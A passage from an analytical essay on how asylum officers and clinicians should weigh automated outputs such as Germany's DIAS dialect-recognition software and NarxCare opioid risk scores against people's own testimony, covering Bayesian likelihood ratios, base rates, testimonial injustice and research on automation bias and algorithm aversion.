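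The software also probably makes more errors for some groups than for others. Beck points out in Verfassungsblog that people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries are hard for it to classify. Mark Liberman, a linguist who directs the consortium that supplied much of BAMF's data, told Mrkaja that individuals often mix languages and varieties, and that he would want a well-documented quantitative evaluation before believing that a system could sort them into precise categories. Suppose the software contradicts 45% of truthful speakers from a border region and 90% of those who falsely claim to come from there. The likelihood ratio for that group would be 2, and an officer who used the average of 7 would give the report far too much weight.

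Human experts may not avoid these problems either. Tobias Bocklet, whose university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS, said in June 2024 that the software classified 86% of dialects correctly and experts only about 77%. These figures are a good argument against treating expert opinion as the truth, but they do little to establish how much weight DIAS deserves, because a tool can outperform experts and still contradict many truthful people. They also come without details of the test, so they may not apply to experts who have the usual 30 minutes of speech.

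The printed percentages don't solve the problem either. Suppose two applicants say they come from the Gulf, and both printouts put Levantine first with 51%, but one gives Gulf 47% and the other 2%. If the software is well calibrated and treats the dialects as equally common, the first result favours Levantine over Gulf by about 1.1 to 1, and the second by about 25 to 1. An officer who looks only at the top line would treat them alike.

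A confidence score usually also includes a base rate, because the program has to start from an assumption about how common each dialect is. If the developers of Karim's tool treated five dialects as equally common, a score of 71% for the dialect of country B corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10 for that dialect over the others. If they assumed that half of all speakers use it, the ratio is only about 2.4. An officer who combined the score with her own base rate would count base rates twice.

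Developers can convert scores into likelihood ratios, but they have to check the results against real cases. According to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, an uncalibrated ratio calculated from a model may misstate the evidence. An output to which the software assigns a ratio of 7 should appear seven times as often among false claims as among true ones.

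### Evidence that shares a cause

Officers usually have more than one indication, and they can use Bayes' rule to combine them by multiplying the ratios. This works only if the errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one source does not make a false alarm from another more likely. If two indications can be wrong for the same reason, multiplying their ratios counts some of the evidence twice.

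In 2022, usable results from BAMF's name analysis supported and contradicted applicants' accounts about equally often. If 8% of those accounts were false, the tool must have contradicted about 45% of truthful applicants, even if it caught every false claim. A contradiction from the name tool would then have a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.2, compared with about 7 for one from DIAS.

In the earlier calculation, the software contradicted 190 people, of whom 120 were truthful. If the name tool's errors were independent, it would contradict 54 of those 120, along with all 70 people whose accounts were false. The officer could then conclude that someone contradicted by both tools had a 56% chance of having given a false account. But if many of the 120 have a parent from across the border, the name tool might contradict 96 of them. That chance would then be 42%, only slightly above the 37%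 based on the dialect report alone.

The officer should ask how much the name result adds once the dialect result is known. A second DIAS test would often add very little. It could correct an error caused by a noisy line, but Karim would still speak like his mother. An expert linguist would hear the same dialect, and so could correct the software's mistakes about his speech but not a mistaken inference from speech to origin. Questions about his school or the road that floods every spring would be more useful, because any errors in the answers would have different causes.

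The interview is independent evidence only if the output did not influence it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an officer who hasn't read the report finds 30% of these 120 truthful applicants vague, and 60% of the 70 others. Vagueness then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the chance of a false account from 37% to 54%. An officer who has read the report asks harder questions and finds 60% of the truthful applicants vague, and 80% of the others. The ratio drops to 1.33, and the chance of a false account rises only to 44%. Vagueness is weaker evidence in the tougher interview because more truthful applicants seem vague.

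If the officer nevertheless gives the vagueness its usual weight, she will overestimate the case against the applicant. She may also interpret a pause as evasion because she expects a lie. Her written decision could then list two reasons for disbelief, the dialect and the vague answers, although the second depends partly on the first.

### Whether base rates are fair to the individual

One objection is that Karim is entitled to a decision about himself, and that other people's lies are not evidence about him. This is partly right. If 95 out of 100 people from a camp had given false accounts, few people would think it fair to refuse the next person from there without an interview. EU asylum law requires an individual examination, which a base rate can't replace.

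However, the objection also applies to the automated output, because the only reason to believe the printout is that the tool was right about other people. An officer who treats a contradiction as evidence against Karim is already using group statistics, so it would be odd to ignore the ones that count in his favour.

An officer who leaves out the base rate usually ends up assuming even odds, because Bayes' rule needs some starting point. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, suggests that even prior odds may be appropriate in many cases. That may be sensible when two parties to a lawsuit offer rival explanations, but for an asylum applicant it means assuming a 50% chance of a false account before considering any evidence. A DIAS contradiction with a ratio of 7 would then raise that chance to 87%, instead of 37%. The German figures also don't fit that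 assumption. If half of all accounts were false and the software had the error rates assumed above, it would have contradicted about 51% of applicants, not 19%.

The objection is more convincing when the base rate is high. If half the claims in a group are false, a truthful applicant faces 87% suspicion after a false alarm, through no fault of their own. The result also depends on which group the officer chooses. Karim has no passport, says he comes from A, and is a young man, and each of these groups may have a different base rate. Officials could easily choose the one that confirms their suspicions.

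The tool itself also produces some base rates. Sudanese applicants have a high rate of contradictions because the tool has no Sudanese label. If officers took that rate to mean that most of these applicants lie, they would wrongly treat the next contradiction as further evidence of lying.

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* notes that one can treat base rates as part of the evidence instead of as a starting point, provided they are relevant and admissible. This suggests a reasonable compromise in which an agency could use one base rate for everyone it tests to decide how seriously to take a contradiction, but forbid officers to treat an applicant's nationality as a reason for disbelief. The agency would lose some accuracy if base rates do differ by nationality. But legal systems often exclude informative evidence for reasons of fairness, and the information excluded here would often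 be unreliable.

### Whether officials can calculate

Another objection is that officers are not statisticians. They have no number for how convincing an interview was, and inventing one could make a guess look scientific. This is a good reason not to make them fill in likelihood ratios, but the agency should still do the calculation once and give officers the result in plain terms, such as "Of every 190 applicants whom this software contradicts, we estimate that about 120 are telling the truth." An officer can understand this without knowing Bayes' rule, though experiments are needed to test whether it would change her decisions.

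Forensic scientists face a similar problem. According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, they disagree about whether experts should only state a likelihood ratio or also tell the decision-maker to multiply their own prior odds by it. Stating only the ratio leaves room for base-rate neglect, because "seven times more likely" is easily mistaken for "probably false". Telling a judge how to reason may seem to go beyond the expert's role, but an agency can instruct its own caseworkers without that problem.

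People can also accept Bayes' rule as a standard without having to think in numbers. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* treats it this way, as a benchmark for comparing explanations. A supervisor could use it to notice that an officer has counted the same dialect twice, or has treated a 37% chance that an account is false as near certainty.

The lack of reliable inputs is a more serious problem than officers' arithmetic. BAMF would have to publish a wide range for false alarms. Even a range as wide as 22% to 100% would be useful, because officers would see that they don't know how much weight a contradiction deserves. They can't learn that from a printout that gives a dialect to the nearest percentage point.

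### From a probability to a decision

What the officer should do also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, even if the probabilities are calculated perfectly. Suppose that an extra hour of questions does one unit of harm to a truthful applicant, and that exposing a false account does five units of good. The extra hour is then worthwhile if the chance of a false account is above one in six, or about 17%. After a DIAS contradiction the chance is 37%, well above this threshold. It is below the threshold before the test, at 8%, and after a supporting report, at 1%, if the software really catches 90% of false accounts.

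If wrongly refusing someone is nine times as bad as wrongly accepting someone, an officer who wants to minimise expected harm should refuse only when the chance of a false account is above 90%. A 37% chance is far too low to justify refusal. The factor of nine is only an illustration, but the low standard of proof in refugee cases makes sense if a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful grant.

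The same figures show how good a tool would have to be to justify a refusal without other evidence. To raise the chance of a false account from 8% to 90%, a contradiction would need a likelihood ratio of more than 100. Even if the tool caught every false account, it could contradict no more than about 1 in 100 truthful applicants, compared with the 13 in 100 assumed in the calculation for DIAS.

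## How testimony differs from an instrument's reading

An officer using Bayes' rule could in principle treat Karim's statement that he comes from A as one more reading, like the dialect printout, since each has a likelihood ratio. Several philosophers and lawyers think this leaves out what is special about testimony. Some also argue that an official who believes a tool over a person can wrong that person, apart from any harm the decision does.

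### Telling and measuring

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, drawing on Edward Craig, distinguishes an informant from a mere source of information. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a paper on how people treat statements by AI systems, illustrates the difference with a thermometer. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but they don't ask whether it is honest, argue with it or accept its corrections, as they do with an informant. Karim's officer can ask him why he is so vague about who ran his town. Karim can then explain his answer or take it back, though unlike the software, he can also lie.

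The philosopher Richard Moran thinks the difference lies in responsibility. Faulkner (2007) sets out his argument in a review of Lackey and Sosa's collection *The Epistemology of Testimony*. If testimony were only evidence of what a speaker believes, it would be odd to prefer it to other signs of belief that are harder to fake. Moran answers that telling someone something gives them an assurance. If the officer overheard Karim complaining to a friend about the floods in A, she would have some evidence that he comes from there. When he tells her so himself, he also accepts some responsibility for what she believes, and she can hold him to it.

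Faulkner points out that speakers can manipulate assurances too. An assurance is also weaker evidence when the speaker badly needs the hearer to accept it, as most asylum applicants do. Moran's account seems to explain why the officer owes Karim a hearing better than it explains how likely Karim is to be right.

Ernest Sosa, in the same collection, sees more similarity between the two sources. He describes instrumental knowledge as what people learn from devices they presume to be reliable, such as GPS receivers. They might defend this presumption by citing what others say about the device, or by generalising from its past results. Sosa argues that neither defence can fully justify the presumption. Learning from what others say requires understanding their words, which he counts as a kind of instrumental knowledge, and learning from past results requires the senses, which he considers the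 instruments people depend on most. At some point, people have to trust a source they haven't checked. Sosa concludes that human testimony "stands with the senses in providing default rational justification", so a hearer may believe it unless she has a reason not to.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer always needs positive reasons to accept what someone says. Global reductionists think you are justified in believing a friend who says he got a puppy only if you have reason to think that people's reports are generally reliable.

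On Sosa's view, Karim starts with some credibility, and the officer has to decide whether the printout is strong enough to cancel it. A reductionist officer would need a reason to give Karim any credibility. The rough calculation from the German figures, in which about 92% of accounts were true, would provide one if its assumptions hold. So neither theory seems to justify starting from disbelief.

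### How each source goes wrong

In 2003, American officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said the arrest had taken place in Mexico. One officer testified that she had taken a GPS reading and typed the coordinates into Google Earth, which put a labelled marker north of the border. Lizarraga-Tirado objected that the marker was hearsay, an assertion made out of court and offered as proof that it is true. The appeals court agreed that a marker placed by hand would have been hearsay. But it considered the program's marker closer to physical evidence and rejected the objection.

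Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), uses the case to argue that some machine outputs need the kind of scrutiny that courts give to witnesses. Lawyers traditionally worry that a person's statement may be insincere or ambiguous, or that the person may have misremembered or misperceived what happened. Roth describes three comparable "black box dangers" in machines, which may be false by design, inarticulate or analytically unsound. All of these could arise in Karim's case:

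| Problem | Karim's testimony | The printout |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | He lies about his home town | The developers made the software name a country even when no dialect in its set fits |
| Unclear meaning | He says "the north", and the interpreter takes him to mean the north of B | The label is "country B", although people in part of A speak the same dialect |
| Mistake | He misremembers the year the militia came | A noisy telephone line distorts his vowels |

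Courts rely on the oath, personal confrontation and cross-examination to expose problems in testimony, but these are much less useful for the printout. The officer who reads it aloud can't explain why it names B, and Roth warns that experts who merely relay a machine's output can make it seem that the machine has been scrutinized when it hasn't. The programmer could answer some questions, but the result also depends on the training data, the recording and how staff ran the test.

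Roth suggests other safeguards, including rules for designing and operating machines, access to source code where necessary, and requirements for corroboration. Parties with access to a program could also question it, in a sense, by running it before trial on inputs of their own choosing, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical cases to an expert. Karim's lawyer might record twenty people known to have grown up in his town. If the software assigned twelve of them to B, the court would learn more than it could from a day of questioning the programmer.

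Testimony loses much of its advantage when the speaker is absent. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* groups the statements of absent people with machine outputs and information conveyed by animals, as evidence whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. If an official rejected Karim's claim without interviewing him, Karim would have no chance to explain himself, and his testimony would lose that advantage over the printout.

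Roth doesn't favour a general ban on risky machine evidence, partly because human weaknesses were a major reason for using machines. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a response to the evidence scholars Cheng and Nunn, argues that many of their proposals for scrutinising machine evidence would help equally with human testimony. This seems right, since an agency that tests its software on speakers of known origin could test its interviewers in the same way.

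People can also deceive through an instrument, so its reading can still depend on their honesty. In *Epistemic domination by data extraction*, a study of BAMF's identification tools, Scheel (2024) notes that applicants can imitate a dialect, borrow a phone or claim not to own one. Caseworkers told him these practices were common. A phone full of contacts in A may support Karim's account, but less strongly if he knew that BAMF would examine it and had time to prepare.

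### Whether preferring the output wrongs the speaker

Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility because of a prejudice about the speaker's social identity. A doctor commits this injustice if he takes a woman's pain less seriously because he thinks women exaggerate. He may also give her the wrong treatment, but the injustice Fricker describes is that he wrongs her as someone capable of giving knowledge to others.

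Pozzi and Scheel apply this idea to automated tools. Their arguments differ in detail, but one can reconstruct the reasoning they share as follows:

1. A hearer should give a speaker the credibility that the available reasons support.
2. A hearer who gives less because of prejudice wrongs the speaker, whatever else happens.
3. Officials and doctors distrust some groups, such as asylum seekers or patients who ask for opioids, before hearing what they have to say.
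4. They use a tool to check these people's statements, and tend to believe the output when the two conflict.
5. The output is not good enough evidence to justify the speaker's loss of credibility.
6. Officials and doctors who prefer the output therefore wrong the speaker.

In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) uses NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, to develop the argument. In July 2020, a hospital discharged a woman called Kathryn while her condition was still precarious, telling her that her chart contained high risk scores. Pharmacies also refused to serve her. She knew she had never misused drugs but couldn't get anyone to act on her word.

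According to Pozzi, doctors treat the score as a marker of trustworthiness, a feature people use to decide whom to believe. Fricker's example of such a marker is being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. Doctors hardly need one when an X-ray shows a broken bone, but they rely on it much more with chronic pain, where the patient's report may be the only evidence. Pozzi cites a study in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles in the prescription databases, except for acute conditions they could verify. This fits her explanation, but the databases also hold records of past prescriptions, so some clinicians may have been reacting to those records rather than to a score.

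Some evidence suggests that the scores are weak. *Algorithmic Opacity in Opioid Risk Scoring*, a preprint, reports an attempt to reproduce NarxCare's scoring from its technical specifications, using prescription and insurance data. Precision, the share of flagged patients who had the outcome in question, ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with a reported benchmark of 0.75. Even at 0.32, about two in three flags would be false alarms. The reconstruction may differ from the commercial product because the company doesn't reveal how it weighs the data, which also makes it nearly impossible for a patient like Kathryn to show what is wrong with her score.

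Scheel argues that asylum officials distrust applicants as a group, and that this distrust then justifies taking data from their phones and voices. He spent two days observing the procedures of BAMF, Germany's asylum agency, at a reception centre in Berlin and conducted 12 interviews. One decision-maker described applicants without papers as a "blank sheet". Scheel takes this to mean that officials give these applicants' own accounts no weight until material evidence confirms them.

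R also described a woman who said she belonged to the persecuted Armenian minority in Turkmenistan. Her husband came from Armenia, but she said she had never been there and had no contacts there. R already doubted her. He explained that it made sense in such cases to ask applicants to switch off their phones, because an officer could then confiscate any phone they took out. Her phone showed many contacts in Armenia and none in Turkmenistan. R asked her about Turkmen presidents, geography and musical instruments, and brought up the phone only towards the end. He rejected her claim, writing that she spoke no Turkmen and couldn't say where the capital was, although she claimed to have lived in Turkmenistan since birth. He also cited the phone data. A Berlin court upheld the decision.

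Scheel sees the case as an example of officials using data to dominate an applicant. It is less clear that R gave her too little credibility, because the phone contradicted a specific statement she had made, and her ignorance of the capital was separate evidence. An Armenian husband could explain the contacts, but not why she denied having them. A more convincing complaint is that R's suspicion came first and led him to both the phone and the difficult questions. He also told Scheel that he looks for three arguments and ends the hearing once he has them, which means he can stop before hearing anything in the applicant's favour.

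Scheel rejects the common criticism that machines now decide asylum cases. His interviewees dismissed the name analysis as useless and called the dialect software a rough compass. They treated outputs as clues that only they could turn into evidence, which strengthened their own authority. The dispute is therefore largely between the applicant and an official who chooses when to rely on a tool. But Scheel goes too far when he writes that officials will generally believe applicants only if the technology confirms their claims. Most phone readouts produce nothing usable, yet in 2024 most applicants without papers whose cases Germany decided on the merits received protection.

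The concern extends beyond asylum. Derya Ozkul, a University of Warwick sociologist who has studied the algorithms used in migration management, discussed with Context why automated border controls may affect citizens too. *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* applies Fricker's idea more broadly to government systems that test or contest people's own accounts.

### Honest mistakes and useful corrections

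Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and a doctor who trusts a bad score may have none. Pozzi mentions that American doctors can face legal action for prescribing too many opioids, which gives them a reason to follow a score even if they believe the patient. If a doctor honestly overestimates the software, it seems more natural to call this automation bias than testimonial injustice.

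Pozzi answers that the score can function as a stereotype. The software groups patients by shared attributes, such as how many doctors they have consulted, and scores each patient according to the group. A woman whose doctors dismiss her pain may consult more of them, so her score could rise because of other people's prejudice, even though having seen five doctors is hardly a social identity. A doctor who reads the score would then pass on that prejudice without sharing it.

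A clinician can also refuse treatment without disbelieving the patient. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes Elizabeth Amirault, who was in severe pain before a hip replacement in 2022. She recalled a nurse practitioner telling her her score was too high for him to give her narcotics. He may have believed she was in pain but thought the drugs too dangerous for her. If so, he might have made a medical error, but he did not treat her as a liar. The dialect software raises the problem more directly, because its output and Karim's testimony both concern where he comes from.

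Pozzi accepts that doctors needn't take testimony at face value and may disregard it if they have valid reasons to distrust a patient. The argument therefore depends on its fifth step, that the output is of poor quality. If an output deserves the weight an official gives it, the official has a valid reason to doubt the speaker, and the charge of injustice fails. The moral argument still requires calculating how much weight the output deserves, but it explains why errors in that calculation matter to the speaker even if the final decision is correct.

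In a 2023 reply to Pozzi from the perspective of psychiatry, George Gillett questioned whether an inaccurate clinician is preferable to an inaccurate model. Pozzi herself cites research showing that clinicians often underestimate women's pain and undertreat black patients. If people's unaided judgement is prejudiced, an instrument might correct it.

Suppose, under the earlier assumptions about DIAS, that an officer believes half of all applicants lie about their origin, when only 8% do. A report that supports an applicant's claim should reduce her suspicion from 50% to about 10%. This would help 87 out of every 100 truthful applicants. For the other 13, the report would contradict their claim and raise her suspicion to 87%. The tool would do much more good than harm to truthful applicants as a group, but it would leave a minority of them considerably worse off.

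This is a strong argument for some use of instruments, but it depends on the officer letting a supporting report change her mind. If she dismisses good results as luck or rehearsal, the tool can only hurt applicants. And if the 13 mostly come from groups that officers already distrust, such as Sudanese applicants whose dialect has no label of its own, the software will reinforce the prejudice instead of correcting it. An agency that wants to defend its tool on these grounds would have to publish false-alarm rates for each group.

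### How well people judge testimony

Testimony can be excellent evidence and still be of little use to someone who can't tell true statements from false ones. Karim knows where he grew up far better than any software does, but the officer can only judge what he says through an interpreter, and her judgment can be wrong.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 people who judged whether others were lying, without special aids or training. The participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. People whose jobs involve detecting lies, such as police officers, did no better than others. This poor accuracy is the starting point for more recent experiments in which people receive an algorithm's verdict on whether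 a statement is a lie.

These figures imply that people judge about 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies, so a judgement of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If 8% of accounts are false, an officer of this skill who decides that an applicant is lying should raise her estimate of the chance that the account is false to just 9%. The assumed ratio for a DIAS contradiction was about 7, so on these numbers an officer who trusts her instincts over the software makes a serious mistake.

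Most of the experiments on lie detection gave people little to go on except a stranger's words and behaviour, and the lies were often about trivial things. An asylum interview is longer, and the officer can check answers against maps and country reports. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond found that people fail to spot lies mainly because liars behave so much like truth-tellers, and less because people look for the wrong signs. Teaching officers to watch for nervousness is therefore unlikely to help much, and asking questions whose answers they can check may help a good deal more.

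Interviewers can also use evidence they already have. In a 2006 experiment, Hartwig and colleagues taught Swedish police trainees to ask suspects questions that touched on the evidence before revealing it. The trained interviewers judged about 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained ones. The technique works because liars tend to deny facts the interviewer can prove. R's questioning of the woman from Turkmenistan followed a similar pattern.

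But in the experiment, the evidence was genuine. Although the technique can make a good instrument much more useful, a truthful applicant confronted with a false alarm will contradict the evidence just as a liar would. Karim will say that he has always lived in A, the officer will produce the printout, and his honest answer will look like a lie. He may have no explanation to give, much like students who denied cheating when the British government relied on a voice-matching result from their English tests.

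Asylum officers often look for inconsistencies between one account and the next. Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner tested this approach in *Discrepancies in Autobiographical Memories* (2002). They interviewed 43 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice about the same two events, one traumatic and one not. Discrepancies were common, and they occurred more often in details the refugees considered peripheral than in central ones. Among people with severe post-traumatic stress, discrepancies also increased with the time between interviews. Delays in an asylum procedure could therefore make some truthful applicants seem less credible.

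The study was small and had no comparison group of people with false stories, so it can't show how often liars contradict themselves, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio for inconsistency. Some liars probably do so all the time, but a person who has memorised an invented story might repeat it more consistently than someone recalling a real event. The study does give officers good reason not to treat a changed date or a forgotten uniform as strong evidence of lying.

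People also sometimes say false things in support of a true claim. Scheel describes what the political scientist Rebecca Hamlin calls a "credibility paradox", in which applicants with genuine claims embellish their stories because they expect officials to disbelieve them. If Karim invents a detail to fill a gap in his memory, the officer may catch the invention and still be wrong to conclude that he comes from B.

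None of this shows that officials should stop assessing testimony. *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases* finds the method used in German courts "far from flawless" but capable of producing convincing decisions. It also concludes that attempts to replace human assessment with seemingly objective technical means have led to arbitrary decisions. An interview can provide information that a dialect test cannot, but the officer has to know which parts to trust.

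The output should be compared with the officer's reading of the testimony. In the earlier calculation, a DIAS contradiction raised the chance of a false account from 8% to 37%. Suppose the officer then interviews Karim and finds him sincere. At the accuracy Bond and DePaulo measured, her impression should lower the chance only to about 34%. Suppose he also correctly describes the school and the road that floods every spring, which 80% of people from the town could do but only 10% of those pretending to come from there. If these answers are independent of the software's errors, they alone would lower the chance from 37% to about 7%, slightly below the original 8%.

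The 80% and 10% are invented, and a well-prepared impostor might know about the road. BAMF could replace such guesses with measurements by using the same later passports that could reveal the software's error rate. It could give officers the recorded interviews of applicants who later produced passports, without the dialect reports, ask the officers to judge each person's origin, and compare their errors with the software's.

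## Over-reliance, under-use and selective use of automated advice

Checking officers' and software's conclusions against applicants' later passports would show how much weight each deserves, but not how much weight officers actually give a printout that conflicts with the applicant's account. Researchers have studied similar choices since the 1990s, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people follow a computer even though better evidence is on the screen in front of them. In others, they make too little use of software that is more accurate than they are.

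### Two kinds of error

Automation bias can lead to what psychologists call commission errors, where people follow a wrong output, and omission errors, where they miss something because the tool did not flag it. If Karim answers the officer's questions well and she still concludes from the printout that he comes from B, she makes a commission error. If the software then matches the next applicant's speech to country A, and she skips the questions that would have exposed a false claim, she makes an omission error. Omission errors are harder to find in asylum files, because people who wrongly receive protection have no reason to appeal.

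Much of the research goes back to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons whenever they passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and other instruments were always right.

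The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave wrong instructions six times, and students followed them 3.92 times on average, or about 65% of the time. The instruments were always correct, so students should have given no weight to an instruction that contradicted them.

These students underestimated the accuracy of the aid's instructions, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Asking an officer how much she trusts the dialect software may therefore reveal little about how she uses its results. The students who made more errors tended to say that the aid let them offload responsibility.

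Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) wrote that the findings should cause alarm about cockpit design, but students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid improved overall performance but also caused errors that students would otherwise have avoided. An agency that looked only at the overall improvement could miss those errors, which would be a serious problem if they mostly affected one group, such as Sudanese applicants.

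Experience does not reliably prevent such errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that both novices and experts become complacent about automated systems and that simple practice does not eliminate this complacency. Working in pairs may not help either. In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone.

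### How researchers measure actual weight

One common measure is how far people move toward the advice. Suppose an officer thinks an applicant is 17, a tool estimates 21, and she settles on 19. She has moved two of the four years between her first estimate and the tool's, so the weight she gave the tool is 0.5:

weight given to advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

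This is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show how far she should have moved or account for the consequences. A move from 17 to 19 turns a child into an adult for legal purposes, whereas one from 19 to 21 may change nothing.

Researchers can also count how often people agree with wrong outputs. They need a comparison group that did not see the outputs, because some people would have made the same mistakes unaided. Even then, agreeing with some wrong outputs does not prove bias. An officer who can't tell which outputs are wrong can avoid following the wrong ones only by ignoring the tool, and she would then lose the benefit of the correct ones. A fair test therefore also counts the correct outputs that people reject. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025), a chapter on AI in police work, describes appropriate reliance as avoiding both stubborn rejection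 and complacent acceptance.

The most informative measure compares how much people change their estimates with the change implied by Bayes' rule. In the rough calculation for DIAS, a contradicting report had a likelihood ratio of about 7 and should have raised the chance of a false account from 8% to 37%. An officer who goes from 8% to 50% has given the report too much weight, as if its ratio were 11.5, while one who goes only to 20% has given it too little, as if the ratio were about 3.

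This measure also separates the weight an officer gives an output from what she believed beforehand. If she had started at 30% instead of 8%, the same report should have raised her estimate to 75%. Two officers who start at 8% and 30% may therefore give the report the same weight, but only the second will think that the applicant probably lied. Researchers who recorded only the officers' decisions could easily mistake this for a difference in trust in the software.

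Researchers can work out how much weight an output deserves only if they know the right answers or have a good substitute for them. These are hard to get in asylum cases and easier to get in medicine.

### Doctors who gave AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists saw each patient's X-ray either alone or with an AI program's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some read the same X-rays with all four combinations of information, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare one radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced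 chest specialists as the right answer.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions could not have made a doctor who followed Bayes' rule less accurate on average, but the radiologists did no better with them than without them. They did better when they saw the clinical history. Their estimates moved toward the AI's predictions, so they hadn't ignored it. The predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

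To explain this, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule that allows for mistakes:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + d × log(odds from the doctor's own information)

For a perfect Bayesian, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what she already knows. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, and automation neglect as b less than d. Their definition compares the weight a doctor gives the AI (b) with the weight she gives her own information (d), so a doctor who gives too little weight to both could still count as biased toward the AI.

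In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information and mistakenly treated its predictions as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Someone can both undervalue a source and double-count it, as an invented example shows. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI also predicts disease, and its prediction taken alone has a likelihood ratio of 5. She gives it half weight by multiplying her odds by the square root of 5, about 2.2, which raises her estimate to 87%.

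- If the AI responded to the same shadow, its prediction might add a ratio of only 1.5 to what she already knew. The right estimate would be 82%, so she has gone too far.
- If the AI detected something she had missed, its prediction might add the full ratio of 5. The right estimate would be 94%, so she has not gone far enough.

According to the researchers' analysis, automation neglect alone would still leave doctors better off with the AI than without it. But treating the AI's predictions as independent of their own information can leave doctors worse off in some cases. The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. An asylum agency can't leave cases to software, but it could take seriously the finding about uncertain predictions. If officers respond as the radiologists did, a printout with a top score of 51% may do more harm than no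 printout.

The radiologists' behaviour resembles algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithmic advice even when it would improve decisions. But only 16% of them said the AI was inaccurate, so people can under-use advice without distrusting it. Aversion can also be reasonable. An officer who refuses to look at the name analysis may lose very little, because its results seem so weak.

Doctors can also over-rely on AI. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. This is compatible with under-use, because someone who gives a tool too little weight overall may still follow it in some cases where it is wrong.

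### Algorithms compared with human experts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow a mistaken score more readily when it comes from a computer than when it comes from a consultant. If people followed both equally, the problem would be deference to advice in general. Participants acted as school board members who could keep only two of three new teachers. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

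The researchers made sure the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. They based the scenario on Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good record.

| Study | Participants | Followed the lowest score when it came from an algorithm | Followed it when it came from consultants |
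|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens could be due to chance, even when both studies are combined. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. None of the studies found evidence of automation bias in the sense of following an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Using citizens in the first two studies was reasonably realistic, because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents.

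It's harder to say whether participants gave the scores the right weight. In each group, between 77% and 89% dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead of going by the scores. The scores had a claimed accuracy of 95%, while the evaluations had no accuracy figure, so participants who believed the claim had good reason to take the scores seriously. Many participants may therefore have under-used them.

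Studies 2 and 3 also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname. For others, her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. This analysis included only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in study 2 and 1,203 in study 3.

| Study and source of the score | Followed the score against a teacher with a Dutch name | Followed it against a teacher with a Moroccan name |
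|---|---|---|
| Study 2, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Study 3, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

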